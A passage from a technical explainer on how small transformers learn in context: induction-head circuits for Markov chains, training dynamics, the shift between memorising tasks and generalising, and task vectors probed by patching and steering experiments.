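1. The first-layer head brings the previous state to each position.
2. The first MLP turns each pair of neighbouring states into a code, λ.
3. The second-layer head averages the codes over the prompt. The average, φ, is a task vector.
4. The second MLP, written as ψ, combines the task vector with the current state and produces the matching row of a stored table.

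The pair code has to be nonlinear. A linear code is the sum of one part that depends on the previous state and another that depends on the current state. Its average over the prompt is the sum of the two parts' averages, which depend only on how often each state occurs, so the information about pairs is lost.

For example, suppose that in chains 1 and 2, A counts as 0 and B as 1, and the linear code is the previous state plus twice the current one. Its long-run average is 0.5 + 2·0.5 = 1.5 for both chains. Now suppose the code is 1 if the two states differ and 0 if they match, which no linear formula can compute. Its average is 0.1 for chain 1 and 0.9 for chain 2. In the example prompt it is 6/8, or 0.75, which is much closer to chain 2.

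The first-layer head can't compute such a code alone, because it only copies the previous state through a fixed matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. The first MLP supplies the nonlinear step, so the circuit uses both heads and both MLPs. One-layer networks in the same study never reached either of the pair strategies.

The traced circuit was clearest in a network trained on 32 chains. With 64 and 128 chains, Gibson and colleagues had to keep many more connections to recover the networks' performance. They believe these networks still encode, average and decode, but that the parts also depend on each other in ways the simple diagram leaves out.

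Park and colleagues offer some independent support for the storage step. They could reconstruct the training chains' transition tables from MLP neurons when the network used retrieval, but not when it used pair estimation.

An encode-average-decode circuit doesn't prove that a network retrieves stored chains, because the average could instead hold the pair frequencies themselves. The second MLP could then read off the relevant row without using a stored chain. With ten states, the table of pair frequencies has 100 entries. Gibson and colleagues built a stripped-down version of the circuit, which approached pair estimation when the task vector had at least about 100 dimensions and the training data were diverse enough. A full transformer could also reach pair estimation with a residual stream about that wide, even when its second-layer head had to attend uniformly, which rules out an induction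 head. The main networks have only 64 dimensions, and their task vectors seem to encode which chain is likely, as discussed in a later section.

### Moving a task vector between sequences

If the second MLP gets its information about the chain only from the task vector, replacing that vector should make the network predict using a different chain. Gibson and colleagues tested this with activation patching in a network trained on 128 chains. They recorded the output of the second-layer head on sequences from one set of chains and inserted it, position by position, while the network processed sequences from other chains.

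In the example, suppose the network is reading a sequence from chain 1 and the current state is A. It should give B a probability of about 0.1. After receiving a task vector from chain 2, it should give B a probability of about 0.9, because the current state is still A but the network now uses chain 2's table.

The networks' predictions closely resembled those of an ideal predictor that infers the chain from the sequence that supplied the vector and takes the current state from the other sequence. The test also worked in the reverse direction, and with 64 chains. For single-state retrieval, patching the output of the first-layer head had the same effect.

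This is strong evidence for the division of labour in the circuit. It also covers the cases with 64 and 128 chains, where tracing connections had given unclear results. However, the patch replaced the head's whole output, so it can't show which directions in that output matter or how the second MLP decodes them.

### Why the induction head appears suddenly

Networks that learn pair estimation spend a long time at the loss of single-state estimation before their loss drops steeply. Edelman and colleagues suspected that the simpler strategy was delaying the better one, so they trained networks on chains whose states are all equally common in the long run, like chains 1 and 2, where counting single states is useless. These networks learned pair estimation much faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on ordinary chains.

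Edelman and colleagues also analysed a simplified model, in which one set of weights controls how far back the first layer attends and another controls the matching in the second layer. The first step of gradient descent moves the second layer towards matching but doesn't make the first layer favour the previous position. That position becomes dominant only in the second step. The theory also predicts that the first layer will temporarily favour positions an odd number of places back, and they observed this in real transformers. But their proof that two steps are enough relies on switching to specially chosen chains for the second step.

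Gibson and colleagues developed a more detailed theory for an unlimited supply of chains. The ten states are interchangeable, since any relabelling gives an equally likely chain, so a whole matrix of attention weights can be reduced to a single number. The resulting transformer has eight parameters, plus learned preferences for attending to positions at particular distances. It has no MLPs, and its prediction is a weighted average of four sources:

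- the current state
- the average formed by the first-layer head
- the average of the original states formed by the second-layer head
- the second-layer head's average of the first-layer averages.

At the start, both heads attend uniformly. The source that repeats the current state is usually a bad guess, so training quickly reduces its weight to zero. The three remaining sources all give the single-state frequencies, and the reduced network reaches the same plateau as a full transformer.

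After that, only two of the attention parameters grow substantially: δ, which sets how strongly the first layer favors the previous state, and β, which sets the strength of the second layer's matching. Both must be large to form a statistical induction head. A rough calculation suggests that the loss falls in proportion to βδ, so its gradient with respect to these parameters would be zero when both are zero. Two negative values would also reduce the loss as much as two positive ones, although negative values lead away from the induction head.

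A more careful calculation reveals two small biases that push both parameters in the right direction.

The bias in δ comes from a slight tendency of random chains to return to the state they were in two steps earlier. With ten states, the chance of this is about 10.8% on average, instead of 10%. The state before the current one is therefore a slightly better guess for the next state than a random earlier state, so attending to it a little more in the first layer improves predictions. This effect comes through the first-layer average, which the finished induction head doesn't use.

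The bias in β exists even while the first layer is still averaging uniformly. Suppose B often follows A. At a position that holds B, the average of the states so far contains slightly more A's than usual, because an A probably came just before. If the current state is A, matching it against these averages favours the B positions a little. The effect at position i is about 1/i, so its sum over N positions is roughly log N.

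Near the plateau, the growth rates are approximately

dβ/dt = I · log N / 3N and dδ/dt = F / 3N,

where t is training time, I is a positive number that depends on the distribution of chains, and F is about 0.08 for random ten-state chains. Both parameters grow steadily while the loss hardly changes. Once they are near 1, the exponentials in the attention weights magnify any further growth, and the loss falls off a cliff. The abrupt drop therefore follows a long period of gradual progress, much like the hidden growth of the circular circuit before grokking in the networks that add modulo 113.

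β grows faster, so it determines the waiting time. Longer sequences weaken the biases, so the wait is proportional to N/log N if training scores only the prediction at the end of a fixed-length sequence. If training scores every position, as is usual, the wait is proportional to N/(log N)². Increasing the number of states from 256 to 1,024 should multiply the wait by about 3.2 in the first case and 2.6 in the second.

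To test the theory, Gibson and colleagues randomly redrew the second-to-last state of each sequence. This removes the tendency to return after two steps but keeps the long-range statistics intact. β still grew in proportion to training time, as predicted, but δ now grew with the square of training time, because it could grow only after β had. This order is close to the one in Edelman and colleagues' model, which lacks the direct route from the first layer to the output. The predicted waiting times also held in the reduced transformer and in a larger one with learned embeddings and a final MLP.

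### Where the theory stops holding

These tests used plain gradient descent, in some cases with momentum, and added a learned number to each attention score to represent distance. With AdamW, an optimiser that divides each gradient by its recent typical size, the waiting time hardly depended on sequence length when every position counted towards the loss. Gibson and colleagues explain that this division cancels the factor that makes long sequences slow. With fixed-length training the wait still varied, which they attribute to random noise in small batches.

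The predicted scaling also failed with rotary position encodings, which represent distance by rotating the query and key vectors instead of adding a separate number, and the researchers have no replacement formula. With large initial weights, δ did not grow in proportion to time, although an extra term in the theory accounts for the difference. With small initial weights, neither parameter followed the simple growth laws.

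Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits of their main networks, which used both AdamW and rotary encodings. The theory gives a plausible reason why an induction head forms suddenly in those networks, but it doesn't predict how long they take to form one.

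## What decides between retrieving a known task and inferring a new one

As task diversity grows, transformers switch from retrieving Markov chains to estimating them, and with longer training they switch back. Similar switches occur in regression, image labelling and arithmetic modulo 29. Researchers have proposed four explanations: a race between circuits, limited storage, a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, and the amount of data per task.

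### How researchers found the two switches

Some of the earliest evidence came from experiments with handwritten characters. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) gave transformers eight labelled characters and asked for the label of a ninth. Each character class kept its label throughout training, so a network could recall the label from its weights, or copy it from a matching example if the prompt contained one. To test for copying, the researchers used new characters and randomly assigned them the labels 0 and 1 in each sequence.

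Networks learned to copy only if the same character tended to appear several times in one prompt and if training covered many classes, each of them rare. Increasing the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 strengthened copying and weakened recall. Giving each class several possible labels also strengthened copying. When all classes were equally common, networks either copied or recalled. A single network did both well when a few classes were very common and most were rare, roughly as words are in natural languages.

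Recall in this task is simpler than retrieving a Markov chain. The network has only one set of labels to store, so it doesn't have to infer from the prompt which stored task applies.

Raventós and colleagues varied task diversity and the number of training sequences per task, using eight-dimensional regression vectors and prompts with up to 16 examples. Adding sequences per task moved the network away from the generalising predictor when there were up to about 16,000 tasks, but closer to it when there were about 33,000 or more. The latter result was unexpected because more training on a fixed set of tasks should make them easier to memorise.

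On unseen tasks, the network beat a memorising predictor that blurs every stored vector by the best possible amount. This is evidence against the explanation that the network still stores the list but remembers each vector imprecisely. The threshold also grew roughly in proportion to the dimension, whereas the number of vectors needed to cover the space grows exponentially.

Researchers found the switch back by training for longer. Chan and colleagues had seen copying fade when some prompts contained no matching example, which is unsurprising because copying can't solve those prompts. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) included a match in every prompt and trained for up to 50 million steps instead of 500,000. Copying still rose and then faded, while the training loss kept falling. Making the networks deeper didn't help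 them keep the ability. More classes slowed the fading, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it.

In regression, weight decay similarly let networks begin to generalise with fewer tasks. But some of the networks trained modulo 29 later lost this ability despite strong weight decay.

### A race between circuits

Gibson and colleagues distinguish two thresholds in the number of Markov chains, K. The lower one, which they estimate at about 94 chains, determines whether a network forms a statistical induction head at all. Few networks form the head only partly. At K = 94, they trained 64 networks that differed only in random seed. Some formed the head early in training, and others had not formed it after 50,000 steps.

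The explanation is that an induction head takes about the same time to develop however many chains there are, while a memorising circuit takes longer when there are more chains. The threshold is the number of chains at which the two times are about equal.

Gibson and colleagues use a simple model to explain why an early lead should matter. Suppose that two circuits give the actual next state the probabilities p_a and p_b, and that the network mixes them:

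p = ϑ·p_a + (1 − ϑ)·p_b.

The gate ϑ lies between 0 and 1. Gradient descent on −log p changes it in the direction of the better circuit:

dϑ/dt ∝ p_a − p_b.

If circuit a gives the right state a probability of 0.3 and circuit b gives it 0.1, the gate ϑ grows. The gate also affects how fast each circuit learns, because circuit a's gradient is multiplied by ϑ and circuit b's by 1 − ϑ. Once ϑ reaches 0.9, circuit b's factor is only 0.1, so it receives a much weaker training signal than circuit a. It can fall behind even if it would have been the better predictor after full training. This argument holds only if the gate changes faster than the circuits and the circuits use separate weights.

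The researchers tested the role of speed with two interventions. First, they slowed the formation of the induction head by altering the gradient for the first layer's attention to the previous state, without changing the network's predictions at any given weights. This roughly doubled the threshold. In the second intervention, they gave the second MLP the identity of the chain that had produced the sequence, which sped up memorising and raised the threshold about tenfold.

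Slowing the induction head is the cleaner test of speed, because the data, the architecture and the available solutions stayed the same. Single-state retrieval, which competes with it at this threshold, doesn't use attention to the previous state. Supplying the chain's identity changes speed, but it also makes retrieval simpler and more accurate, because the network no longer has to identify the chain from the prompt. An explanation based on accuracy and simplicity would therefore predict a shift in the same direction.

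### Rivals that share parts

The assumption of separate weights doesn't always hold. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied the character task in a two-layer transformer without MLPs, using 12,800 classes and two labelled examples per prompt. After copying had faded, the network recalled the query's label but could output it only if that label appeared somewhere in the prompt, though it could appear beside the wrong character.

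The researchers tracked the change by swapping the labels of the two examples. A network that copies gives the swapped label, and a network that recalls gives the label it learned in training. The networks mostly copied at first and recalled at the end.

During this switch, almost all the relevant change occurred in the first layer, whose heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to their own position. When the researchers put the final second-layer weights into earlier versions of the network, behaviour hardly changed except in versions from the very start of training. The two strategies therefore share the second layer. In the Markov chain networks, pair estimation and pair retrieval instead share the first layer's attention to the previous state and differ in what the second layer does.

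Sharing components can help the strategy that eventually loses. When labels changed in every sequence, so that only copying could work, the network stayed on a long plateau. It learned quickly when the researchers gave it second-layer and output weights from a network that had finished ordinary training. Weights from a network trained only on prompts where copying was useless also helped, if taken after about 10 to 32 million sequences. Earlier weights were not yet useful, and later ones were too specialised. Copying therefore seems to emerge quickly partly because the slower strategy builds a component that copying can use. The researchers call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

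They reproduced the pattern with a small loss function:

loss = (E₁ + μ)·E₂ + α·‖a‖²·‖d‖².

E₁ is the error of copying, which is zero when the vectors a, b and c have the right values. E₂ is the error of the rival strategy, which needs d, b and c. The vectors b and c represent the shared second layer, while a and d represent the two competing uses of the first layer. The last term penalises using the first layer in both ways at once. Because d has 160 entries and a has 20, the rival strategy takes longer to learn. If μ is positive, even perfect copying leaves some loss, which only the rival strategy can remove. In simulations, copying formed first and then faded.

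If μ is zero, the faster strategy stays. This suggested that copying would last in a real network if it were made as accurate as recall. In ordinary training, the matching example was a different drawing of the query's character, which made the match harder to find. When the researchers used the identical drawing, copying persisted in the small network and showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer one. Learning speed may therefore decide which strategy appears first, but whether it lasts depends on which one eventually reaches the lower loss.

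### Limited storage

In the Markov chain task, retrieval has the lower loss on training chains, so a network with an induction head still has something to gain from memorising. Gibson and colleagues measured how long this takes. They started the clock when pair estimation appeared and stopped it when the training loss fell below the loss of the pair-estimation predictor. A network can't achieve that without using information about the particular chains on the list. The waiting time followed

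Δτ ∝ (K₂ − K)^(−γ),

with γ close to 2 and K₂ close to 7,000. With an exponent of 2, halving the distance to K₂ quadruples the wait, so a network would need about four times as long with 5,250 chains as with 3,500. Above K₂, Gibson and colleagues expect networks never to return to retrieval. On this view, transient generalisation is a form of overfitting that occurs between the two thresholds.

They also estimated what share of the chains each network would eventually memorise. This share declined beyond about 256 chains, and extending the trend gave zero at about 5,000. The two estimates agree reasonably well, but both are extrapolations based on four seeds, and no finite training run can show that a network would never memorise.

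To find out what limits storage, the researchers used their simplified version of the encode-average-decode circuit, which receives neighbouring pairs directly instead of finding them through attention and can't form an induction head. With few chains, this version does better than pair estimation on training chains and worse on new ones. The researchers searched for the number of chains at which its advantage on training chains disappears.

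Adding a second hidden layer to the first MLP hardly changed this number, while removing one of the second MLP's two hidden layers cut it tenfold. The number also grew roughly exponentially with the length of the task vector, up to about 100 dimensions. Recognising a chain thus seems comparatively easy, and the main difficulty is producing the right probabilities once the network has recognised it. A ten-state chain has 90 free probabilities, so 7,000 chains have 630,000 in total.

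The stripped-down circuit shows that a decoder of limited size can produce such a threshold. One could test this directly in the full transformer by enlarging the second MLP and checking whether K₂ rises.

### A trade-off between accuracy and simplicity

Wurgaft and colleagues make no claims about circuits. They treat training as if it were Bayesian inference about which predictor to use, and write the network's output as

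p = σ(η)·M + (1 − σ(η))·G.

M and G are the probabilities that the memorising and generalising predictors give to the next token. The function σ turns the score η into a weight between 0 and 1. The score is

η = γ·N^(1−α)·(L_G − L_M) − ln 2·(C_M^β − C_G^β),

where N is the number of training steps, L_G and L_M are the two predictors' average losses on the training tasks, and C_G and C_M are their complexities. To estimate a predictor's complexity, the researchers compressed its program and data with several standard tools and took the smallest result. The memorising predictor has to include the list of tasks, so its complexity grows with task diversity. The constants α, β and γ are fitted to the network's outputs (this γ is unrelated to the exponent above).

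Whether the network memorises its training tasks or generalises to new ones depends on two terms. The first is the evidence in favour of memorising, which accumulates during training with diminishing returns. The second is a penalty for complexity. Early in training the penalty dominates, and the network generalises. Later the evidence can outweigh the penalty, and the network switches to memorising, so its generalisation is transient. Adding training tasks delays the switch because it increases the penalty and shrinks the difference in loss between memorising and generalising.

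Setting η to zero gives the number of steps at which the network is halfway between the two predictors:

N* = [ln 2·(C_M^β − C_G^β) / (γ·(L_G − L_M))]^(1/(1−α)).

If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the fraction in brackets would quadruple N*. N* would approach infinity as the two predictors became indistinguishable on the training tasks, so generalisation could last even with unlimited storage.

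Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on regression, a labelling task and draws from an urn with hidden proportions, which is the same kind of problem as the loaded die. They fitted the three constants on some combinations of task diversity and training length, then predicted the network's outputs on others without using its weights. Across many tests, the formula explained 97% of the variation in regression outputs on average, and the rank correlation on the urn task was 0.97. In the urn task, the time to transience grew faster than the number of tasks, as predicted, but at the highest diversities it was longer than predicted.

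The formula fits closely with only three constants, but it does not predict the effect of network size. Networks with wider MLPs memorised more, and the formula matches this only because the fitted β is smaller for them. The fits also cover only sequences from training tasks and only two predictors, whereas the Markov chain task has four.

The weight σ(η) plays the same role as the gate ϑ in the race, but only the race model lets chance affect the outcome. For a given number of tasks and steps, σ(η) has a single value, so networks that differ only in their seeds should behave alike. The 64 networks trained on 94 chains did not, possibly because the two tasks differ. A network can solve the urn task by averaging the prompt, without the induction head whose sudden formation makes the race so sharp.

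### Data per task

In most of these experiments, adding tasks leaves less data for each one. Yan and colleagues separated the two changes. Three common tasks supplied 90% of their training sequences, and a growing number of rare tasks shared the remaining 10%. Networks switched from retrieval to inference as the number of rare tasks grew. When they kept the data per rare task constant, the networks did not switch within the range they could test. Widening the residual stream from 32 to 512 dimensions, or training for longer, only delayed the switch. They conclude that data per task drives the switch, not network capacity.

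The result on data is important, but the conclusion about capacity goes too far. If a wider network switches later, capacity does affect the threshold, as limited storage would predict. Keeping data per task constant also increases the total data on rare tasks as their number grows. According to the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, more training favours memorising in any case. The formula also implies that increasing data in proportion to the number of tasks would eventually be too little to keep the network memorising, because N* grows faster than the number of tasks. The switch might therefore return at a higher diversity than Yan and colleagues could test.

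The regression results are harder to reconcile with this explanation. Above the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found, training on four times as many sequences per task moved the network towards the generalising predictor. If data per task were decisive, the extra sequences should have moved the network away from that predictor.

Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the result at high diversity. In their urn task, even networks trained on many tasks slowly drifted towards memorising, which suggests that the regression networks might have done the same with more training. But when Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller network for longer, to 2 million steps, its threshold stayed between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. With 4,096 tasks, that training gave about 250,000 sequences per task.

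They also recorded when this network came closest to the generalising predictor before turning back. Up to 1,024 tasks, this time grew as the number of tasks to the power 0.47, so it nearly doubled when the number of tasks quadrupled. With more tasks, the network kept approaching the generalising predictor until training ended. Raventós and colleagues interpret this difference as a real change in how the network learns, but their learning rate declined during training, which could have hidden a slow drift back.

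The order in which strategies appear also differs between the studies. Yan and colleagues' networks began with retrieval, and those trained on many rare tasks later switched to inference. Gibson and colleagues' networks began with single-state estimation. This is probably because the three common tasks make up most of the training data and a network can memorise them quickly.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

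Some of the disagreement disappears once we separate the questions. The race explains which strategy a network develops first, while storage and the trade-off concern which one it keeps. Gibson and colleagues similarly argue that their two thresholds reconcile earlier accounts based on speed and on capacity. The regression threshold seems more like their upper threshold than their lower one, because it depends on which way further training moves the network.

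Explanations of what happens in the long run still conflict. The table lists what each one implies for three changes to the same experiment. These implications are inferences from the arguments, not published predictions.

| Explanation | Slow down one circuit | Add tasks, with data per task constant | Enlarge the part that stores tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | The first strategy to appear can change | Inference still appears first above the lower threshold | Matters if it speeds up memorising |
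| Storage | No lasting effect | Retrieval fails above a fixed number of tasks | That number rises |
| Trade-off | No role in the formula | Inference returns at high enough diversity | More retrieval, through a smaller β |
| Data per task | No lasting effect | Retrieval continues | Little effect |

The Markov chain task is good for testing this because both thresholds already have estimates. An experimenter could train networks on 14,000 chains, twice the estimated storage limit, with as much data per chain as is given to networks that memorise 1,000 chains. The learning rate would have to stay constant so that a slow drift could continue, and each setting would need many seeds.

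If the training loss fell below that of pair estimation, the current estimate of the storage limit would be wrong. If it did not, the experimenter could enlarge the second MLP and, separately, train the original network for several times as long. If only the larger MLP succeeded, that would favour limited storage as the explanation. If only the longer training succeeded, that would favour the trade-off, because the network would have needed more data per chain but no more capacity.

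## Whether the network represents the hidden variable

We can't tell what a network's activations represent from its accuracy, or from whether it retrieves a stored task or infers a new one. In the modular task, the network can answer correctly by ratio matching, without computing a or b. In regression, it can average the answers to inputs that resemble the query.

Decoding the hidden variable from the activations is some evidence that the network represents it, but a probe can succeed for other reasons. If a prompt in the modular task contains the example (1, 0) → 6, the coefficient a is 6, and a probe can appear to find a just by reading the answer at that position. A useful control is to train the same kind of probe on the raw examples and check whether the activations do better. A probe can also pick up the prediction instead of the variable behind it. For a loaded die, the two are almost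 the same after many rolls, because the ideal prediction is then the list of hidden probabilities. Every accurate network therefore has to contain that list somewhere.

A stronger test is to write a different value of the hidden variable into the activations and check whether the predictions change to match.

### Task vectors as averages

Yan and colleagues applied such tests to three tasks with known ideal predictors: loaded dice, Markov chains with six states, and regression with six-dimensional vectors and noisy answers. The networks had 6 layers for dice and Markov chains and 16 for regression, with a 128-dimensional residual stream. In the first experiments, each network trained on only three dice, three chains or three regression vectors.

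They define the task vector of task k, at a given layer, as

θₖ = lim (E[hₜ | task k] − μₜ), as t goes to infinity.

Here hₜ is the residual stream at position t, E[hₜ | task k] is its average over sequences from task k, and μₜ is its average over all tasks. The task vector is therefore what the task adds to the average activation once the prompt is long. In practice, the researchers averaged over many sequences per task and 15 to 30 late positions. The vectors sum to zero by construction, and with three tasks they form the corners of a triangle in a plane.

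Anyone can compute such averages for any network, so they are useful only if single sequences stay close to them. Yan and colleagues measured how much the residual stream still varied at the last position among sequences with the same task and the same current token. At most 3% of the total variation remained for dice, 7% for Markov chains and 8% for regression. This is the test proposed in an earlier section for the networks modulo 29, to check whether different examples of one task leave the network in the same state. In Yan and colleagues' networks they do, though only for three tasks that each network had seen many times.

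In the middle layers, the effects of the task and the current token also add up almost independently:

hₜ ≈ μₜ + θₖ + ν,

where ν depends only on the current token. For Markov chains this breaks down towards the output. The share of the explained variation that comes from particular combinations of chain and token is 2% in the third of the six layers and 51% in the last. The likely reason is that the last layers hold the prediction, which depends on the chain and the current state jointly.

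The researchers checked this by predicting the residual stream from the chain, the current token and the network's output together. In the third and fourth layers, the chain accounted for about 70% of the variation that the token and the output left unexplained. In the last layer, the output accounted for 86% of the variation that the chain and the token left unexplained. The middle layers of the Markov networks therefore encode which chain produced the sequence, not just the network's prediction of the next token.

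### Weights that follow the evidence

After a short prompt, several tasks are still possible. Yan and colleagues found that the residual stream then contains a weighted mix of the task vectors:

hₜ ≈ μₜ + β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + β₃θ₃ + ν.

The weights are nonnegative, sum to one, and are close to the probabilities that the Bayesian predictor assigns to the three tasks given the same prompt.

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose the task vectors lie at (2, 0), (−1, 1.7) and (−1, −1.7) in their plane, and the three chains give the token A a probability of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 after the current token.

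| Length of the prompt | Weights of the three tasks | Point in the plane | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | (0, 0) | 0.50 |
| A few tokens | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | (1.10, 0.17) | 0.74 |
| Many tokens | 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | (1.85, 0.05) | 0.88 |

The point starts in the centre of the triangle and moves towards the first corner as evidence for the first chain accumulates. The prediction changes with it, because the Bayesian predictor mixes the three chains' predictions using the same weights that determine the point's position.

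In the fourth layer of the Markov network, the weights accounted for 98% of the variation in the true Bayesian probabilities, and the task with the largest weight was the most probable task at almost every position. When the researchers repeated the calculation with random vectors of the same length, the task with the largest weight was still the most probable one 72% of the time, but the weights accounted for only 16% of the variation. Agreement on the most probable task would therefore have been weak evidence by itself.

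The result also holds without task labels. When the researchers grouped the activations by themselves, after allowing for the current token, every group contained sequences from a single chain. The resulting vectors matched the Bayesian probabilities as well as those obtained with labels.

A representation like this is enough for ideal retrieval. Yan and colleagues prove that two further transformer layers could turn it into the Bayesian prediction. The first looks up the next-token probabilities for each combination of task and current token and mixes them using the weights. The second takes logarithms of the mixed probabilities, which the network's final step converts back into probabilities. The proof does not show that the trained networks use such layers.

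### Writing in a different mixture

To test whether the network uses the weights, the researchers drew new weights at random and changed only the part of the residual stream in the task plane to match them. They then compared the network's output with the ideal prediction for the new weights. This method can insert mixtures that no sequence produced, unlike the patching experiments on the retrieval circuit, which moved task vectors from one sequence to another.

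The average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target prediction fell from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains and from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice. In regression, the typical error fell from 2.8 to 1.1. The Markov network was also tested with several controls.

| What the researchers inserted into the Markov network | Divergence from the target |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.23 |
| The target mixture | 0.06 |
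| Only the task with the largest weight in the target | 0.09 |
| The target mixture with two tasks swapped | 0.14 |
| The target mixture with all three tasks relabelled | 0.20 |
| The target mixture, using random vectors | 0.22 |

The swapped and relabelled mixtures lie in the same plane as the correct one, so their worse results show that each corner of the triangle corresponds to a particular task. Even the fully relabelled mixture did slightly better than no intervention, probably because an untouched network is usually near a corner, while a random target is usually somewhere in the middle.

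The third row shows that much of the effect doesn't require a mixture. Mixing matters most when several tasks have similar weights. Across all three tasks, a predictor that always chose the most likely task did well near the corners of the triangle and badly in the middle, where the steered networks remained accurate.

The experiment is good evidence that, for seen tasks, these networks represent the hidden variable as probabilities over a short list of tasks. It provides much less evidence about long lists. Mixture weights can be recovered uniquely only if the number of tasks exceeds the number of dimensions by at most one, so a 128-dimensional residual stream could hold unique weights for at most 129 tasks.

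### Unseen tasks use other directions

No corner of the triangle corresponds to an unseen die or chain. To see where networks represent such tasks, Yan and colleagues used the training mixture described in the last section, with three main tasks and up to 1,024 rare ones. The activations on unseen tasks lay largely in the plane of the three main task vectors when the mixture had few rare tasks, but almost entirely outside it when there were many.

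A plane is a cramped place for unseen tasks. A list of six probabilities has five free values, while a point in a plane has two coordinates. Yan and colleagues turn this into a theorem for tasks with discrete outputs. Suppose the predictions vary in d independent directions and the task vectors span k dimensions. Then some unseen task must lie at a distance from the task subspace of at least

(c − δ)/L − C/(2^(d/k) − 1).

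Here δ is the network's largest error, L limits how sharply its predictions can change with its activations, and c and C are constants that depend on the task and the network. The bound is informative when d is much larger than k. In these experiments d is 5 and k is 2, so the second term is C/4.7, which may be large enough to cancel the first. The theorem also doesn't specify the direction in which the activations should leave the plane.

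In the trained networks, the two planes were almost perpendicular. Two random planes in 128 dimensions are nearly perpendicular too, so this result is not very striking. On a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical, the average overlap between random planes is 2/128, or about 0.016.

Yan and colleagues therefore tracked how the directions that mattered most for predictions on unseen chains changed over training. Up to about step 3,000, the overlap of these directions with the task plane was 0.08 to 0.14, several times the chance level. It then fell to between 0.014 and 0.026 while the network was learning to handle unseen chains, so the separation was learned. But the final overlap is no smaller than chance, so the two subspaces could equally be unrelated or have been pushed to right angles by training. They tentatively suggest that training does push them to right angles,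 because information about an unseen task would disturb the weights of the main tasks if both shared the plane.

### A double dissociation

If the two subspaces have different functions, damaging one should impair only the main tasks and damaging the other should impair only the unseen tasks, a pattern psychologists call a double dissociation. Yan and colleagues measured the impairment as a share of the in-context gain, the amount by which the prompt lowers the network's loss. The table gives averages over a band of middle layers.

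| Task | Task subspace suppressed: main tasks | Task subspace suppressed: unseen tasks | Other subspace suppressed: main tasks | Other subspace suppressed: unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Damage above 100% means the network did worse than it would have without the prompt. Suppose the prompt lowers the loss from 1.8 to 1.3, a gain of 0.5. Damage of 132% then raises the loss by 0.66, to 1.96. This can happen because the researchers subtracted more than the whole component. For Markov chains they subtracted 2.5 times the component, which reversed its direction and so gave the network false information. The percentages therefore don't measure the share of the skill that each subspace carries.

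The task subspace came from the main task vectors. The other subspace came from a search restricted to directions orthogonal to the task subspace, excluding those that encode the current token. For dice and Markov chains, the search was for the six directions whose suppression most hurt performance on the rare tasks, so a large effect on those tasks was guaranteed if such directions existed. It is more informative that suppressing them spared the main tasks, because the search used no sequences from main or unseen tasks. Suppressing six random directions in the same way lowered performance by only about 3%.

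The exact figures are uncertain. The table gives 13% damage to unseen Markov tasks, but an appendix to the same paper gives about 0 to 1% for the same layers. When the researchers repeated the dice and Markov experiments with three new seeds and the same layers, the sizes of the effects varied, but the dissociation appeared every time. It disappears in the last layer, where suppressing either subspace affects both kinds of task.

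For unseen chains, the task plane also contains information that a probe can find but the network hardly uses. An unseen chain's transition frequencies account for about half of the variation in where its activations fall in the plane, presumably because the position reflects which main chains it resembles. Yet suppressing the plane barely worsens predictions on unseen chains.

### What the other subspace contains

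The directions used for unseen tasks mostly encode the prompt statistics that the generalising predictor needs. In the last layer of the dice network, the frequencies of the six faces so far account for 88% of the variation along these directions. In the last layer of the Markov network, the frequencies of the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state account for 75%.

For dice, the running frequencies are both an estimate of the hidden variable and the prediction itself, so this result can't show which of the two the network represents. The Markov statistics cover only the row of the hidden table needed for the next prediction. In regression, the network's running estimate could be a weight vector ŵ or only the answer for the current input, ŵ·x. Yan and colleagues found that the answer accounted for up to 83% of the variation and the weight vector for almost none.

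This resembles the result for the modulo-29 networks, which seem to work without the coefficients. But the search in the regression task covered only two directions, and a weight vector has six entries, so the full vector could be elsewhere in the residual stream.

In the first three layers of the Markov network, statistics of this kind account for at most 4% of the variation along the directions that the search found. Yet suppressing those directions badly hurts predictions on unseen chains, so these layers must be computing something that is not yet a count of transitions. Yan and colleagues say their account does not explain how the network generalises to unseen tasks.

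### A hidden string of brackets

Task vectors require that the task and the last few tokens are enough to predict the next token. The two subspaces still appeared when Yan and colleagues trained networks on chains in which each token depends on as many as ten earlier ones.

They also built a task that breaks the condition. The hidden variable is one of the 16,796 balanced strings of 20 brackets. The sequence consists mostly of random digits from 0 to 5, but at each position, with probability 0.25, the next bracket of the hidden string replaces the digit. With the shorter hidden string (()()), for example, a sequence might begin 3 ( 0 5 ( 2 2 ) 4. No fixed number of recent tokens is enough, because any number of digits can separate two brackets, and a closing bracket may match one from far back.

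The network reached a nearly optimal loss, but its activations didn't cluster around a small set of averages. At the points where distant brackets have to match, the last three brackets explained almost none of the variation in the activations, and the number of brackets still open explained only 16% to 42%. The complete list of brackets so far explained about 97%, so the network had evidently kept the whole list.

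Yan and colleagues conclude that task vectors do not exist where no compact summary of the context is available, but this task may have such a summary. If all the strings are equally likely, an ideal predictor needs to know only how many brackets have appeared and how many are still open. For example, the beginnings `(()` and `()(` both contain three brackets with one still open, and they have the same possible continuations. A network that used only these two numbers would have the same state after both, but this network distinguishes them. The lack of a task vector may therefore have less to do with what the task requires than with what the network happened to learn, perhaps because remembering a list of at most 20 brackets is easy for it.

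In either case, the network predicted well without the kind of representation that worked for dice and Markov chains. Averaging the activations for each string would still have produced vectors, but they would have described the network poorly.

### Forcing the hidden variable through a bottleneck

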